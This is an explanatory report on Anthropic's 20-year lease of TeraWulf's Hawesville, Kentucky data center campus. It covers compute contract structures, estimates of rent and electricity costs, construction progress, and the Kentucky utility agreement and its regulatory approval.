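# Anthropic's Kentucky data center lease with TeraWulf and its 2026 compute deals

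## What does an AI company buy when it secures compute?

Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company that develops the Claude family of language models. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, defines that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. On 6 July 2026, TeraWulf (2026), a data center company that started out mining bitcoin, announced that Anthropic had leased a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years at an expected total rent of about $19 billion. The lease is one of many contracts through which Anthropic secured compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, in 2026.

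A recent training run for a leading language model took about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, spread over hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide for the research institute Epoch AI. Companies use several times that amount on experiments and models they never release. Answering a single prompt takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, so a trillion answers use about as much arithmetic as one final training run. Agents that write software use far more per task than a chatbot does. Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that its business depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

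### The layers of compute

Compute depends on several physical layers, and a different company can own each one. The first is land with a grid connection, which consists of high-voltage transmission lines and a substation whose transformers lower the voltage to a level that buildings can use. The second is a building with switchgear, backup generators, batteries and cooling plant. The third is accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They sit in racks of servers connected by a fast network. The data center also needs someone to buy electricity, replace failed parts, keep the coolant moving and assign work to the chips.

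Most of the money goes into the accelerators. A cost model by Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a typical American AI data center with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computers at $8.5 billion, if a large cloud company owns and runs it. The model's assumptions about power prices and usage imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7 percent of the total. Chips also age faster than buildings, so in the model each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, against 13 cents for a dollar spent on the facility. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. The facility's mechanical and electrical systems still account for close to a third of total spending, according to an estimate by Bernstein, an investment research firm, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.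 Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent, transformers 5 percent, and uninterruptible power supplies and cooling about 4 percent each.

The grid connection is cheap by comparison but slow to get, so a company with the money for chips may have no power to run them. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* explains that utility studies, shortages of transmission capacity and long waits for equipment can delay a project by several years.

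This is why Anthropic often buys the layers separately. Its S-1 describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (quoted in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Some of its building and power contracts run 20 years, while its leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom run five, so a building could outlast several generations of hardware. Global Data Center Hub adds that a building leased today can take whichever chips are ready when it opens, since Anthropic's models already run on four chip families. That is probably a little too optimistic, because racks differ in how much power and cooling they need, and the landlord has to design for a particular level of each.

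### Critical IT load and gross power

Developers measure a data center's size in megawatts (MW) in two ways. Critical IT load is the power available to the computers. Gross power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. At Hawesville the critical IT load is about 401 MW, and Data Center Frontier puts the gross power at up to 480 MW, about 1.2 times the critical IT load.

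That is a fairly tight ratio. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers at full load draw about 1.4 times the power of their computers, and at that ratio 480 MW would support only about 343 MW of critical IT load. TeraWulf seems to be counting on overhead about half as large. Epoch AI's cost model uses a ratio of 1.14, so the plan is not far-fetched, but that figure averages energy use over time, and a grid connection has to carry the load on the hottest afternoon of the year.

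Besides accelerators, critical IT load includes the servers' ordinary processors and networking parts, and the equipment that connects servers to each other. By Epoch AI's ratios for a recent Nvidia system, a critical IT load of 401 MW would include about 230 MW for accelerators, which is slightly less than half of the site's gross power. Other chips would give a different split. The choice of measure affects comparisons between deals, because a campus looks 20 to 40 percent larger when it is announced in gross megawatts than in critical IT load.

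### Four kinds of contract

Under a cloud contract, the customer buys only computing. The provider (for Anthropic, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft) pays for, owns and runs the chips, in data centers that it owns or rents. This is the least work for the customer, but it carries a particular risk for Anthropic because its three big cloud suppliers also sell their own AI. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in the S-1 that these suppliers could put their own needs first, and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders.

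An AI company can also rent a cluster, a large group of accelerators wired to work together, from a company that built it for its own use. Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, whose AI division trained Grok 4 at one of the Colossus data centers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the Colossus deal at more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW. SpaceX's prospectus describes the deal as a cloud services agreement, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is less certain of keeping the capacity than it would be under a long lease.

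The Hawesville deal is a data center lease. The landlord finds the site, connects it to the grid, constructs the building and keeps the power and cooling running. The tenant supplies chips that it owns or leases, and either runs them or hires someone to run them. Sometimes another company sits between the landlord and the AI company. At Lake Mariner, another TeraWulf campus, in New York State, the data center operator Fluidstack rents the buildings and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Landlords need not be technology companies. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would own a new company that develops and operates data centers and leases them to Anthropic.

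A chip lease covers only the accelerators. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one in which AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this single transaction, borrows from investors, buys racks of Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks. The racks still need a building, so a chip lease makes sense only with a data center lease or something like it. Anthropic calls this combination Anthropic Direct. It leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that partners run for it.

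| Contract | Land, grid connection and building | Accelerators | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | Provider owns or rents them | Provider buys and owns them | Provider runs everything |
| Rental of another company's cluster | Cluster's owner provides them | Cluster's owner has already bought them | Cluster's owner runs the site |
| Data center lease | Landlord pays for them, mostly with borrowed money, and collects rent | Tenant brings its own or leased chips | Landlord runs power and cooling; tenant or a hired operator runs the computers |
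| Chip lease | Not included | Leasing company buys them, mostly with borrowed money, and collects rent | Customer arranges it separately |

Cloud computing costs more per megawatt than data center space because it includes the chips. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) puts recent rentals of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year, and a powered shell, meaning a building with electricity but no chips, at about $2 million. TeraWulf's expected rent at Hawesville, spread evenly over 20 years, is about $2.4 million per megawatt a year. A billion dollars therefore rents several times as many megawatts of data center space as of cloud computing, but Anthropic still has to obtain chips for the data center.

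### Who carries the risk

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer owes money for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's minimum commitments to its three large cloud providers work this way, though *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity. Anthropic therefore bears the risk of having ordered too much, while the supplier bears the risk of building late. Anthropic's own customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a threat to Anthropic's margins if demand slows.

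A pass-through clause charges the customer whatever the supplier paid for something, usually energy. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic will bear the fuel cost there with no cap, so that part of its bill will rise in proportion to the price of gas.

Contracted revenue, such as TeraWulf's $19 billion, is the rent a landlord expects over the whole lease if it delivers the site and the tenant pays. At Hawesville, rent on each part of the campus starts only when TeraWulf hands that part over. Until then, the tenant has what accountants call a "lease not yet commenced", which it must disclose but does not record as a debt on its balance sheet.

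Landlords and leasing companies borrow most of the money they need and repay it from the customer's payments, so a lender to a data center project studies the tenant about as closely as the building. Anthropic is hard to judge as a tenant. Its revenue has grown extraordinarily fast, but Epoch AI observes that fast growth is not the same as a long record of steady cash flow, and that lenders ordinarily want a higher return for that uncertainty.

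One way around the problem is a backstop, a promise by a third party to pay if the tenant does not. Preferably, the third party has a long history and a strong credit rating. In the TPU lease it is Broadcom, which profits when customers deploy more TPUs. Investors lent $24 billion of the money at 5.75 percent with Broadcom's backstop, and another $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent without it. On $24 billion, the difference in rates comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth less than that, because the lenders it protects also get repaid first. For the higher rate, the other lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the racks.

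### Why bitcoin miners had what AI companies lacked

Bitcoin miners compete for newly issued coins by running machines that repeat a simple calculation. Electricity is their main running cost, so they sought out large supplies of cheap power, often near power stations and closed factories. In late 2023 Ben Gagnon, then chief mining officer of the Canadian miner Bitfarms, concluded that the company's power supplies were worth more than its mining machines (Tully, 2026, *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*). Bitfarms is now becoming a data center company named Keel Infrastructure. Outside buyers have reached a similar view. The developer AiOnX is paying $500 million for a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets to convert its sites (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*).

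These companies hold the parts of a data center project that are slow to obtain. An old industrial site may come with transmission lines, a substation, industrial zoning, water supply and neighbors who are used to heavy industry. The wait for such things has grown as demand has risen. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' electricity use grew 17 percent that year, while electricity demand worldwide grew 3 percent. The investment bank William Blair calls power "the constraint on AI compute" in a report recommending TeraWulf's approach, but the bank is not neutral, since it trades TeraWulf's shares and hopes to earn fees from the company.

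Gas turbines are another way to get power quickly. Ostrovsky cites a 140 MW data center that xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, used them to bring into service in 122 days. Nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that worsens lung disease, then spiked in nearby Memphis neighborhoods. An old site with a working grid connection can avoid at least some of that pollution.

Much of what is built on a mining site is of little use for AI, though. Each mining machine works alone, needs little internet bandwidth, and can stop at any time with no loss except income. Miners could therefore use sheds or shipping containers cooled by fans, with little or no backup power. Training a model uses thousands of accelerators on a single job, so a power cut can interrupt all of them and one slow connection can delay the whole job. The chips are also packed so closely that modern data centers cool them by running liquid through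 metal plates.

The converted site needs a new cooling system, batteries that carry the load until generators start, a dense internal network and fiber-optic lines to the outside. It also needs a sturdier building to hold heavy racks, and staff must be able to service the power and cooling without switching off the computers. Data Center Frontier values the liquid cooling, backup batteries and other equipment in TeraWulf's Lake Mariner project with the suppliers Schneider Electric and Motivair at over $290 million.

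At Hawesville, TeraWulf bought a closed aluminum smelter rather than a bitcoin mine, so it contributed its experience in finding power and building around it. The site already had power lines and a substation. Data Center Frontier reports that TeraWulf must still bring in switchgear, transformers, cooling, generators, network equipment and the workers to assemble it all before Anthropic can install any racks.

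## What did Anthropic agree to in Hawesville?

Anthropic agreed to rent about 401 MW of critical IT load for 20 years at the Hawesville campus, which TeraWulf calls Justified Data. It can then extend the lease twice, by five years each time. When TeraWulf announced the deal in July, it expected to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and all 401 MW by early 2028.

Rent on each part of the campus starts when TeraWulf formally delivers it. Nazar Khan, the company's chief technology officer, described this process at its Lake Mariner campus on an August earnings call, according to StatementDog's bilingual transcript, *TeraWulf Inc. (WULF) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Each building there contains several data halls, the rooms that hold the racks. Workers first check that the electrical and cooling equipment is installed correctly. They then power up one system at a time while the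 customer brings in and connects its racks. Finally, they test whether everything performs as the contract requires. Once a hall passes, the customer starts paying rent on it. Hawesville will probably follow much the same procedure for its three buildings.

### How the rent changes over time

The $19 billion averages $950 million a year over 20 years, or $197 per kilowatt a month, the unit landlords usually use to quote data center rents. Data Center Frontier cautions that the actual payments will differ from the average, partly because of scheduled rent increases.

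TeraWulf has not announced the size of the increases, but its second-quarter results allow an estimate. TeraWulf (2026) expects up to about $33 billion if Anthropic uses both extensions. The ten extra years would therefore bring in $14 billion, or $1.4 billion a year, 47 percent more than the average for the first 20 years.

Rent that starts at R and rises by the same fraction g every year totals R × ((1 + g)<sup>n</sup> − 1) / g over n years. For this total to be $19 billion after 20 years and $33 billion after 30, g has to be about 2.7 percent and R about $730 million, which would bring the rent to $1.2 billion in the twentieth year. Because TeraWulf rounded both totals, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 3.4 percent. The method fails if the extensions reset the rent to the market rate at that time.

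TeraWulf's profit target also suggests that the rent starts below the average. Khan told analysts that the Anthropic lease should earn a "mid-teens" yield on cost, which is yearly profit before financing costs as a share of the cost of building the campus. TeraWulf aims to keep about 85 percent of its rental income after operating expenses. A first-year rent of $730 million would therefore leave $620 million, or 16 percent of the roughly $3.9 billion that 401 MW would have cost at the prices TeraWulf assumed in the summer. The average rent of $950 million would yield 21 percent, which is above the target.

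Chief executive Paul Prager said the lease also "creates a framework for future expansion", but the present grid connection leaves little room for it. In August, TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* still gave a construction budget for about 370 MW of computers. The lease provides for another 31 MW on the same connection, apparently by allowing less power for cooling and losses. At the average rent, those 31 MW are worth $73 million a year. A much larger expansion would need more power from the grid or a generator on the site.

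TeraWulf did not disclose in its July release or August results under what conditions Anthropic could end the lease early, or what TeraWulf would owe if it delivered late. It is also unclear whether the 20-year term runs separately for each building. The early termination terms matter most for the size of Anthropic's commitment. If Anthropic could leave after ten years, it would be committed to only about $8 billion of the $19 billion, because rent rises 2.7 percent a year.

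### How TeraWulf got the site and found a tenant

TeraWulf bought the site from Century Aluminum on 2 February 2026, five months before it announced the lease. Data Center Frontier reports that TeraWulf paid $200 million in cash and gave Century 6.8 percent of the subsidiary developing the campus. Including the estimated value of that stake and transaction costs, the purchase came to about $301.9 million. The stake is non-dilutive, which normally means Century's percentage will not shrink as TeraWulf puts in more money.

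The property covers 790 acres and came with fiber-optic lines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026). TeraWulf considers just over 250 of those acres buildable. The purchase cost about $750,000 per megawatt of critical IT load, while TeraWulf expects to spend $10 million or more per megawatt on construction.

TeraWulf's chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, said on the August call that other companies had also wanted the Hawesville capacity, and that TeraWulf had since steered them to Muskie, its site in eastern Kentucky. Muskie will not have power until late 2028. Khan added that customers had already taken most of the capacity due to open anywhere in 2027, or were close to doing so. Executives have an incentive to tell investors that demand is strong, but a tenant did sign for the whole campus within months of the purchase. Anthropic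 probably could not bargain hard on price.

Anthropic's Hawesville lease is directly with TeraWulf. At Lake Mariner, Anthropic rents through Fluidstack, so any design change has to go through that company. Prager told analysts that working directly with Anthropic would make the Hawesville campus more efficient to build and run. Anthropic should also avoid paying Fluidstack's margin, though someone else will have to do the work in Kentucky that Fluidstack does at Lake Mariner.

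### Where construction stands

By November, workers were putting in pilings, the columns that carry a building's weight down to firm ground. Griffin (2026) reports in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that TeraWulf had contracted the engineering company Fluor to design and build all three data centers. Khan said the drawings were about 90 percent complete and that TeraWulf expected to finish them by 1 December. He put progress on long-lead equipment, which takes the longest to arrive, at more than 80 percent.

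TeraWulf now plans to deliver the campus in stages from late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. In July it had said "early 2028" for the full 401 MW, so it may deliver the last hall a few months later than Anthropic first expected. The late 2027 start also looks tight. On the August call, Khan described a construction cycle of 12 to 15 months. Counted from early November 2026, that would put the first building between November 2027 and February 2028.

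TeraWulf's record at Lake Mariner is a reason to expect some delays in Hawesville. For one building at Lake Mariner, its customer requested about 43 design changes, each of which affected the cost and the schedule. TeraWulf also struggled to find electricians and had to hire a second electrical contractor, with about 1,000 electricians on site at the peak. In July, TeraWulf and Fluidstack agreed on later delivery dates. In August, Khan still expected the first hall of the next building to earn rent from late September. Griffin reports that in November TeraWulf was still expecting this "shortly", although the equipment in two halls was already running.

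That is a delay of weeks, and TeraWulf can reuse much of what it learned. Hawesville's design is more settled than Lake Mariner's was at this stage, and Fluor has worked with TeraWulf's managers on power plants before. But Anthropic may want changes of its own, especially if it picks different chips after construction starts.

Construction has also become more expensive. In the summer, TeraWulf assumed $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of critical IT load. By November it expected $10 million to $12 million, or $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion for 401 MW. Khan had warned in August that electricians' hourly wages were rising gradually and were hard to pin down in advance, while equipment suppliers' prices were mostly firm by the time a lease was signed. TeraWulf still gives the contracted revenue as about $19 billion, so it seems to be paying the extra cost itself. Based on the rent estimated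 above, its first-year yield would then fall to between 13 and 15.5 percent. Fluor's contract is to include a guaranteed maximum price, but in November the two companies were still working it out.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf paid about $150 million toward design changes its tenant requested and expects more than $300 million in extra rent over ten years in return. If the Hawesville lease works the same way, Anthropic can change the design at a late stage but will pay much more rent.

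TeraWulf had invested $353 million in Hawesville by the end of June, including the $200 million cash price of the site. Most of the spending is still to come, and TeraWulf plans to borrow much of it. By August, the company held permits for stormwater, water withdrawal and building in the Ohio River floodplain, but it had not yet applied for an air permit for the backup generators.

### Who pays for the buildings and who pays for the computers

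TeraWulf will pay for the campus's buildings and permanent power and cooling equipment, a cost it put at $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion in its August filing with the state. Anthropic will pay about $10 billion for the computing equipment.

The $10 billion is TeraWulf's estimate, not Anthropic's. TeraWulf gave it to Kentucky officials who wanted to know how much tax the project would bring in, so it didn't need to be exact. It comes to about $25 million per megawatt, which may be low. 22V Research puts the market rate for renting Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year. At that rate the owner would recover $25 million in less than two years, before paying for the building and power. Either chip rentals are extremely profitable or the best chips cost more than TeraWulf assumed, and probably both are true to some extent.

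TeraWulf's filing mentions server racks but doesn't name a chip. Google's TPUs are a reasonable guess, because Google had agreed by early November to guarantee Anthropic's rent (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). But a rent guarantee doesn't necessarily require Anthropic to use Google's hardware, and Anthropic also uses chips from Nvidia and Amazon. The drawings are nearly finished, so Anthropic has presumably at least told TeraWulf how much power and cooling each rack will need.

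The two companies will also divide the staffing. TeraWulf expects to employ 95 people full time, including 40 operators, 16 relief operators and 15 maintenance technicians. Based on its experience at Lake Mariner, it thinks the tenant may need up to 95 more. Even if each of those 190 people cost $150,000 a year, the total would be under $30 million, about 3 percent of the average rent.

### What a year at Hawesville would cost

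A rough yearly cost for the full campus has three large parts: rent, electricity and computing equipment.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $19 billion, spread evenly over 20 years | $950 million | 30% |
| Electricity | Full operation, at the market prices TeraWulf assumed in August 2026 | $233 million | 7% |
| Computing equipment | $10 billion, spread evenly over five years, with no interest and no resale value | $2.0 billion | 63% |
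| Total | | About $3.2 billion | 100% |

The electricity figure comes from TeraWulf's tax estimates. TeraWulf expects the local school district's 3 percent tax on electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, which implies purchases of about $233 million. The state's 6 percent sales tax, which TeraWulf expects to raise $14 million, implies the same amount. If the campus drew its full 482 MW around the clock, it would use 4.2 million megawatt-hours a year and pay about $55 for each. Epoch AI's model of a typical American data center, scaled down to 401 MW, implies a similar electricity bill of about $237 million.

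The $3.2 billion total is also plausible, since Epoch AI's model gives about $3.4 billion for a data center of this size. The total leaves out several smaller costs that Anthropic may have to pay, such as staff, server repairs, taxes, outside network connections and Google's guarantee.

Rent's share of the total depends mainly on the equipment. If the chips last only three years, their yearly cost rises to $3.3 billion and rent falls to 21 percent. If they last seven, rent makes up 36 percent. If Anthropic financed the equipment at about 6.2 percent, the average rate on its TPU lease, the equipment would cost $2.4 billion a year and rent would make up 27 percent. If the equipment cost $20 billion instead of $10 billion, rent would make up 18 percent. In the first full year, when rent is probably closer to $730 million, its share would be about 25 percent under the table's other assumptions.

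If Anthropic replaced the campus's equipment every five years at the same price, it would spend $40 billion on it during the lease, about twice the rent. A full set of idle racks would lose about $5.5 million of value a day, so Anthropic would benefit from ordering its chips late enough that they do not sit in a warehouse.

### Who pays for the electricity

TeraWulf's subsidiary will buy electricity from the local utilities under an agreement that passes on the wholesale market price. TeraWulf has not said in its releases whether Anthropic will reimburse the cost.

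Anthropic will very likely pay for the power. A bill of $233 million would take a quarter of the average rent and almost a third of the estimated first-year rent. If TeraWulf paid that itself, it would keep well under 85 percent of its rental income. It would also bear the risk of power prices changing over 20 years, with a rent agreed in 2026. Fleury's remarks to analysts about avoiding too much debt suggest the company would not want that risk.

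If Anthropic pays for the power, it will spend about $1.2 billion on space and power in an average year, plus $21 million in school and sales taxes. It may also have to cover local property taxes, which TeraWulf expects to exceed $15 million in the first full year, since landlords often pass them on to a tenant that occupies a whole site. If TeraWulf instead pays for the power out of the rent, Anthropic's total for the year falls to $2.95 billion, and its deal is considerably better than the announced price suggests.

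## Why a closed aluminum smelter in Kentucky?

Aluminum smelters separate the metal from its ore with a powerful electric current that runs day and night, so a large smelter needs about as big a grid connection as a large data center. TeraWulf's Nazar Khan told Data Center Frontier that Century Aluminum's smelter in Hawesville drew about 480 MW almost continuously for 40 years. Century stopped production there in 2022 after power prices surged, and has since picked Oklahoma for its next smelter, but the power lines and substation remained in Hawesville.

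Five separate 161-kilovolt lines feed the site. If they shared 482 MW evenly, each would carry about 96 MW, or about 120 MW if one failed. Khan said building such a connection today would be enormously expensive, and it could also take years.

The Hawesville site can skip most of that. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid and wholesale power markets across much of the central United States, still lists the smelter's connection point under the name BREC.Century, and the data center will take its power there. TeraWulf signed an electricity agreement for 482 MW on 20 March 2026 and had the state's approval by 21 August, less than seven months after it bought the site. TeraWulf's other Kentucky site, Muskie, has to wait until late 2028 for power.

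Even with the old connection, the agreement takes effect only once Century has handed over its transmission rights and TeraWulf has taken over, or replaced, Century's contracts for protective relays and emergency power cuts. MISO and a federal lender to rural utilities must also approve, unless all the parties agree to waive that condition. In June, the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Commission Staff's Second Request for Information to Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026) raised the possibility that MISO might also require a "remedial action scheme", which usually means automatic equipment that disconnects a customer when a fault threatens the grid.

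Any party can withdraw from the agreement if any of its conditions is still unmet on 20 September 2027, 18 months after signing. TeraWulf told regulators that it wanted to start drawing power that month.

A data center can also operate at higher power prices than a smelter can. Electricity typically makes up about a third of the cost of smelting aluminum, but only about 7 percent of the estimated yearly cost of Anthropic's campus. If power prices doubled, a smelter might well have to close, while the campus's yearly cost would rise by about 7 percent.

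### How the electricity agreement works

TeraWulf's subsidiary signed the agreement with two customer-owned cooperatives, Kenergy and Big Rivers. Kenergy distributes power locally and is the only company that may sell retail electricity at the site. Big Rivers generates and transmits power for Kenergy and the other local cooperatives that own it. For the campus, Big Rivers will buy up to 482 MW through MISO instead of using its own power plants, and Kenergy will resell the power to TeraWulf at cost.

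MISO's markets trade energy and capacity separately. Energy is the electricity itself, which MISO prices hour by hour. By 6 a.m. each day, TeraWulf must estimate how much the campus will use in each hour of the next day, and Big Rivers bids for that amount in advance. If the campus uses more or less than estimated, TeraWulf pays or receives the difference. Capacity is a commitment from a power plant or other resource to be available when the grid needs it. MISO auctions capacity for a year at a time, with a price for each season, and Big Rivers must secure enough for the campus's expected peak plus a reserve.

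| Charge | How the agreement sets it | Yearly amount at 482 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and capacity | MISO's market prices, with no markup | Most of about $233 million, at the prices TeraWulf assumed |
| Transmission | Big Rivers' regulated rate, on at least the reserved 482 MW | More than $10 million |
| Big Rivers' adder | An extra charge per kilowatt, on at least the reserved 482 MW | More than $15 million, rising after three years |
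| Kenergy's adder | An extra charge per kilowatt, on at least the reserved 482 MW | More than $1 million, rising after three years |

TeraWulf owes the transmission charge and the adders even if the campus uses much less than 482 MW. These charges begin the month after TeraWulf reports that construction is complete or the load first passes 50 MW, whichever comes sooner, so TeraWulf will probably pay for the whole connection before most of the racks are installed. It must wait six years before giving notice of a smaller reservation, and the notice period is at least 18 months, so it will pay for at least 7.5 years, or about $195 million at the starting rates. If TeraWulf shrinks the reservation, Big Rivers will charge a higher adder on each remaining kilowatt.

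Market prices are a much larger risk. At full load, an increase of $10 per megawatt-hour (MWh) would add about $42 million to the yearly bill. Big Rivers has no duty to lock in prices in advance, according to its *Response to Commission Staff's Second Request for Information* (2026). TeraWulf can ask it to arrange contracts with particular generators, at TeraWulf's cost and risk. If Anthropic reimburses the power bill, as seems very likely, it has good reason to want some of those contracts.

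The power agreement's first term is 15 years, five years shorter than that of Anthropic's lease. It then renews for five years at a time unless one party gives two years' notice, so one renewal would cover roughly the rest of the lease's first term. If the utilities declined to renew, TeraWulf would probably keep its power supply but have to negotiate new terms, because Kentucky law requires utilities to serve customers in their territory.

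TeraWulf must post collateral worth twice the highest monthly bill that Big Rivers expects, and separately prepay or secure a full year of capacity. Two months is about the least that would cover a default, because a customer that stopped paying could use about 60 days of power before Kenergy cut it off. Kenergy bills for each month after it ends, payment is due on the 20th, and Kenergy must give ten days' notice before cutting off an unpaid account. On a yearly bill of $233 million, two average months come to about $39 million.

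A winter storm could use up that collateral quickly. Big Rivers calculated that the most expensive 48 hours of the 2025–26 winter, during Winter Storm Fern, would have cost the campus about $10 million in energy, or $430 per MWh. That is roughly a quarter of the collateral, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission's staff suspected that the estimate left out some charges. Under the agreement, once unpaid bills exceed the collateral, Big Rivers bills the excess every day, and Kenergy can cut off the power without notice if the money does not arrive by the next business day.

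Big Rivers and Kenergy can also cut the campus's supply in an emergency. In its energy plan, TeraWulf told the state that if MISO orders cuts at the highest alert level, the data center "will be curtailed before any Rural Load". But under the agreement, the campus "may" lose power before other customers, apart from those on interruptible rates, who go first. That wording allows the utilities to put households ahead of the data center but does not clearly require it.

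Such a power cut would stop the computers, because the emergency generation TeraWulf planned in June was only for network rooms and building systems. It totaled 10 MW, about 2 percent of what the campus will draw. Anthropic could restart a training run from its last saved copy and send users' requests to other data centers, so a few hours without power would be expensive but not disastrous.

### How Kentucky approved the agreement

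The Kentucky Public Service Commission opened Case 2026-00115 on 12 May to investigate whether the agreement was reasonable, and suspended the agreement until as late as 13 October. In a motion later that month, TeraWulf (2026) asked for a ruling by 27 July so it could finalize its financing. TeraWulf announced Anthropic's lease on 6 July, before the commission had ruled, and the ruling took longer than TeraWulf had requested.

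The Kentucky Public Service Commission's staff sent Big Rivers 26 questions in May and another 21 in June. In *Commission Staff's First Request for Information to Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), they asked whether existing customers could end up paying if TeraWulf used less power, left early or defaulted. They also asked why the agreement had no penalty for early termination, and requested a figure for the "net benefit" to existing customers that Big Rivers' tariff requires.

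The state attorney general, who represents consumers in rate cases, asked for a list of benefits and risks and for any study of marginal cost, the extra cost of serving this one customer. The cooperative replied in Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) that such an analysis "would result in marginal cost of $0". That figure is odd for a customer that may need $233 million of electricity a year, but Big Rivers evidently meant that TeraWulf would reimburse everything.

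Big Rivers said its due diligence consisted mainly of negotiating terms that put the risk on TeraWulf. It also modeled seven sample bills, using past capacity prices and a mix of past and forecast energy prices. The sample bills help estimate what TeraWulf would owe, but they cannot show how the campus would affect other customers' bills.

In June, the Kentucky attorney general announced in his *Attorney General's Notice Regarding Supplemental Data Requests and Intervenor Testimony* (2026) that he would ask no further questions and offer no testimony. The only other parties to the case, Kenergy and TeraWulf, had signed the agreement. On 28 July, Big Rivers filed a joint motion for a decision on the existing record. The commission therefore had sworn answers from Big Rivers and TeraWulf, but no testimony from an expert working for the customers.

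On 6 August, before the commission ruled, Governor Andy Beshear announced an executive order against what he called the "harmful impacts" of data centers (Niemeyer, 2026, *Beshear issues executive order to protect against 'harmful impacts' of data centers*). Executive Order 2026-494 requires developers to give the state's Energy and Environment Cabinet an energy plan that explains how they will avoid raising other customers' electricity costs. They must also commit to paying their full share of state and local taxes and to answering residents' questions in public. According to the Kentucky Association of Counties, Beshear directed the commission to reject utilities' requests to recover data center costs from other customers.

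Critics doubted that a governor can give the commission such an instruction. Beshear insisted that the order was "fully enforceable", according to Z93 Country's *Beshear defends executive order on data centers* (2026). That question was not tested at Hawesville, where TeraWulf filed its energy plan eight days after the order and argued that the March agreement already met every requirement. The order may matter more for Muskie, where TeraWulf is at an earlier stage.

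The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the agreement on 21 August. In its 30-page order, it found "adequate protections" for customers, including if the data center uses far less electricity than planned (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*). The commission attached few conditions (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2026). Big Rivers and Kenergy need its approval to amend the agreement, and TeraWulf has to file its noise and air pollution studies when it finishes them.

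### Will other customers pay more?

Electricity bills in Hancock County were rising before the data center came. Gary Elder, who worked at the smelter for 40 years, told the commission at a public meeting in July that he was worried data centers would push bills up further. TeraWulf and Big Rivers say other customers will bear none of the cost.

TeraWulf covers most of the costs that Big Rivers and Kenergy would otherwise pay directly. It pays for the power, the transmission service and any new grid equipment, and must deposit the estimated cost of that equipment in advance. A general clause also makes it responsible for any other charge from serving the campus. If TeraWulf defaulted, the utilities would lose the future income from the adders and the lines would be idle, as they have been since 2022, but Big Rivers would have no new power plant to pay off.

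This protection matters to local customers because a large user has left them with costs before. Big Rivers is still recovering costs from when Century's smelters left its system. Under a commission-approved mechanism, Big Rivers first keeps enough income to cover its interest costs 1.3 times. Of anything above that, 60 percent pays down old debts to the utility, including those from the smelters, and 40 percent goes back to customers as bill credits. If the full $25 million from Big Rivers' adder and the transmission charge came in above the threshold, $10 million a year would go to customers as credits and $15 million would go toward the old debts, though the real amounts could be lower.

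The claim is much weaker for costs that reach people through the market. In its energy plan, TeraWulf argued that other customers face no additional cost because the campus buys from MISO rather than from Big Rivers' plants, but those purchases could raise other people's costs. All buyers in a MISO zone pay the same auction price for capacity in a given season, so 482 MW of new demand can make capacity more expensive for everyone who needs to buy it. Energy prices can rise too, because MISO has to call on more expensive plants as demand rises.

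If the campus added $10 per megawatt per day to the capacity price in Zone 6, which covers much of Indiana and western Kentucky, a utility that had to buy 1,000 MW would pay an extra $3.65 million a year. Utilities with enough plants of their own would pay little or nothing extra, because they would also earn more on the capacity they sell into the auction. Big Rivers has its own plants, so its members have at least some protection.

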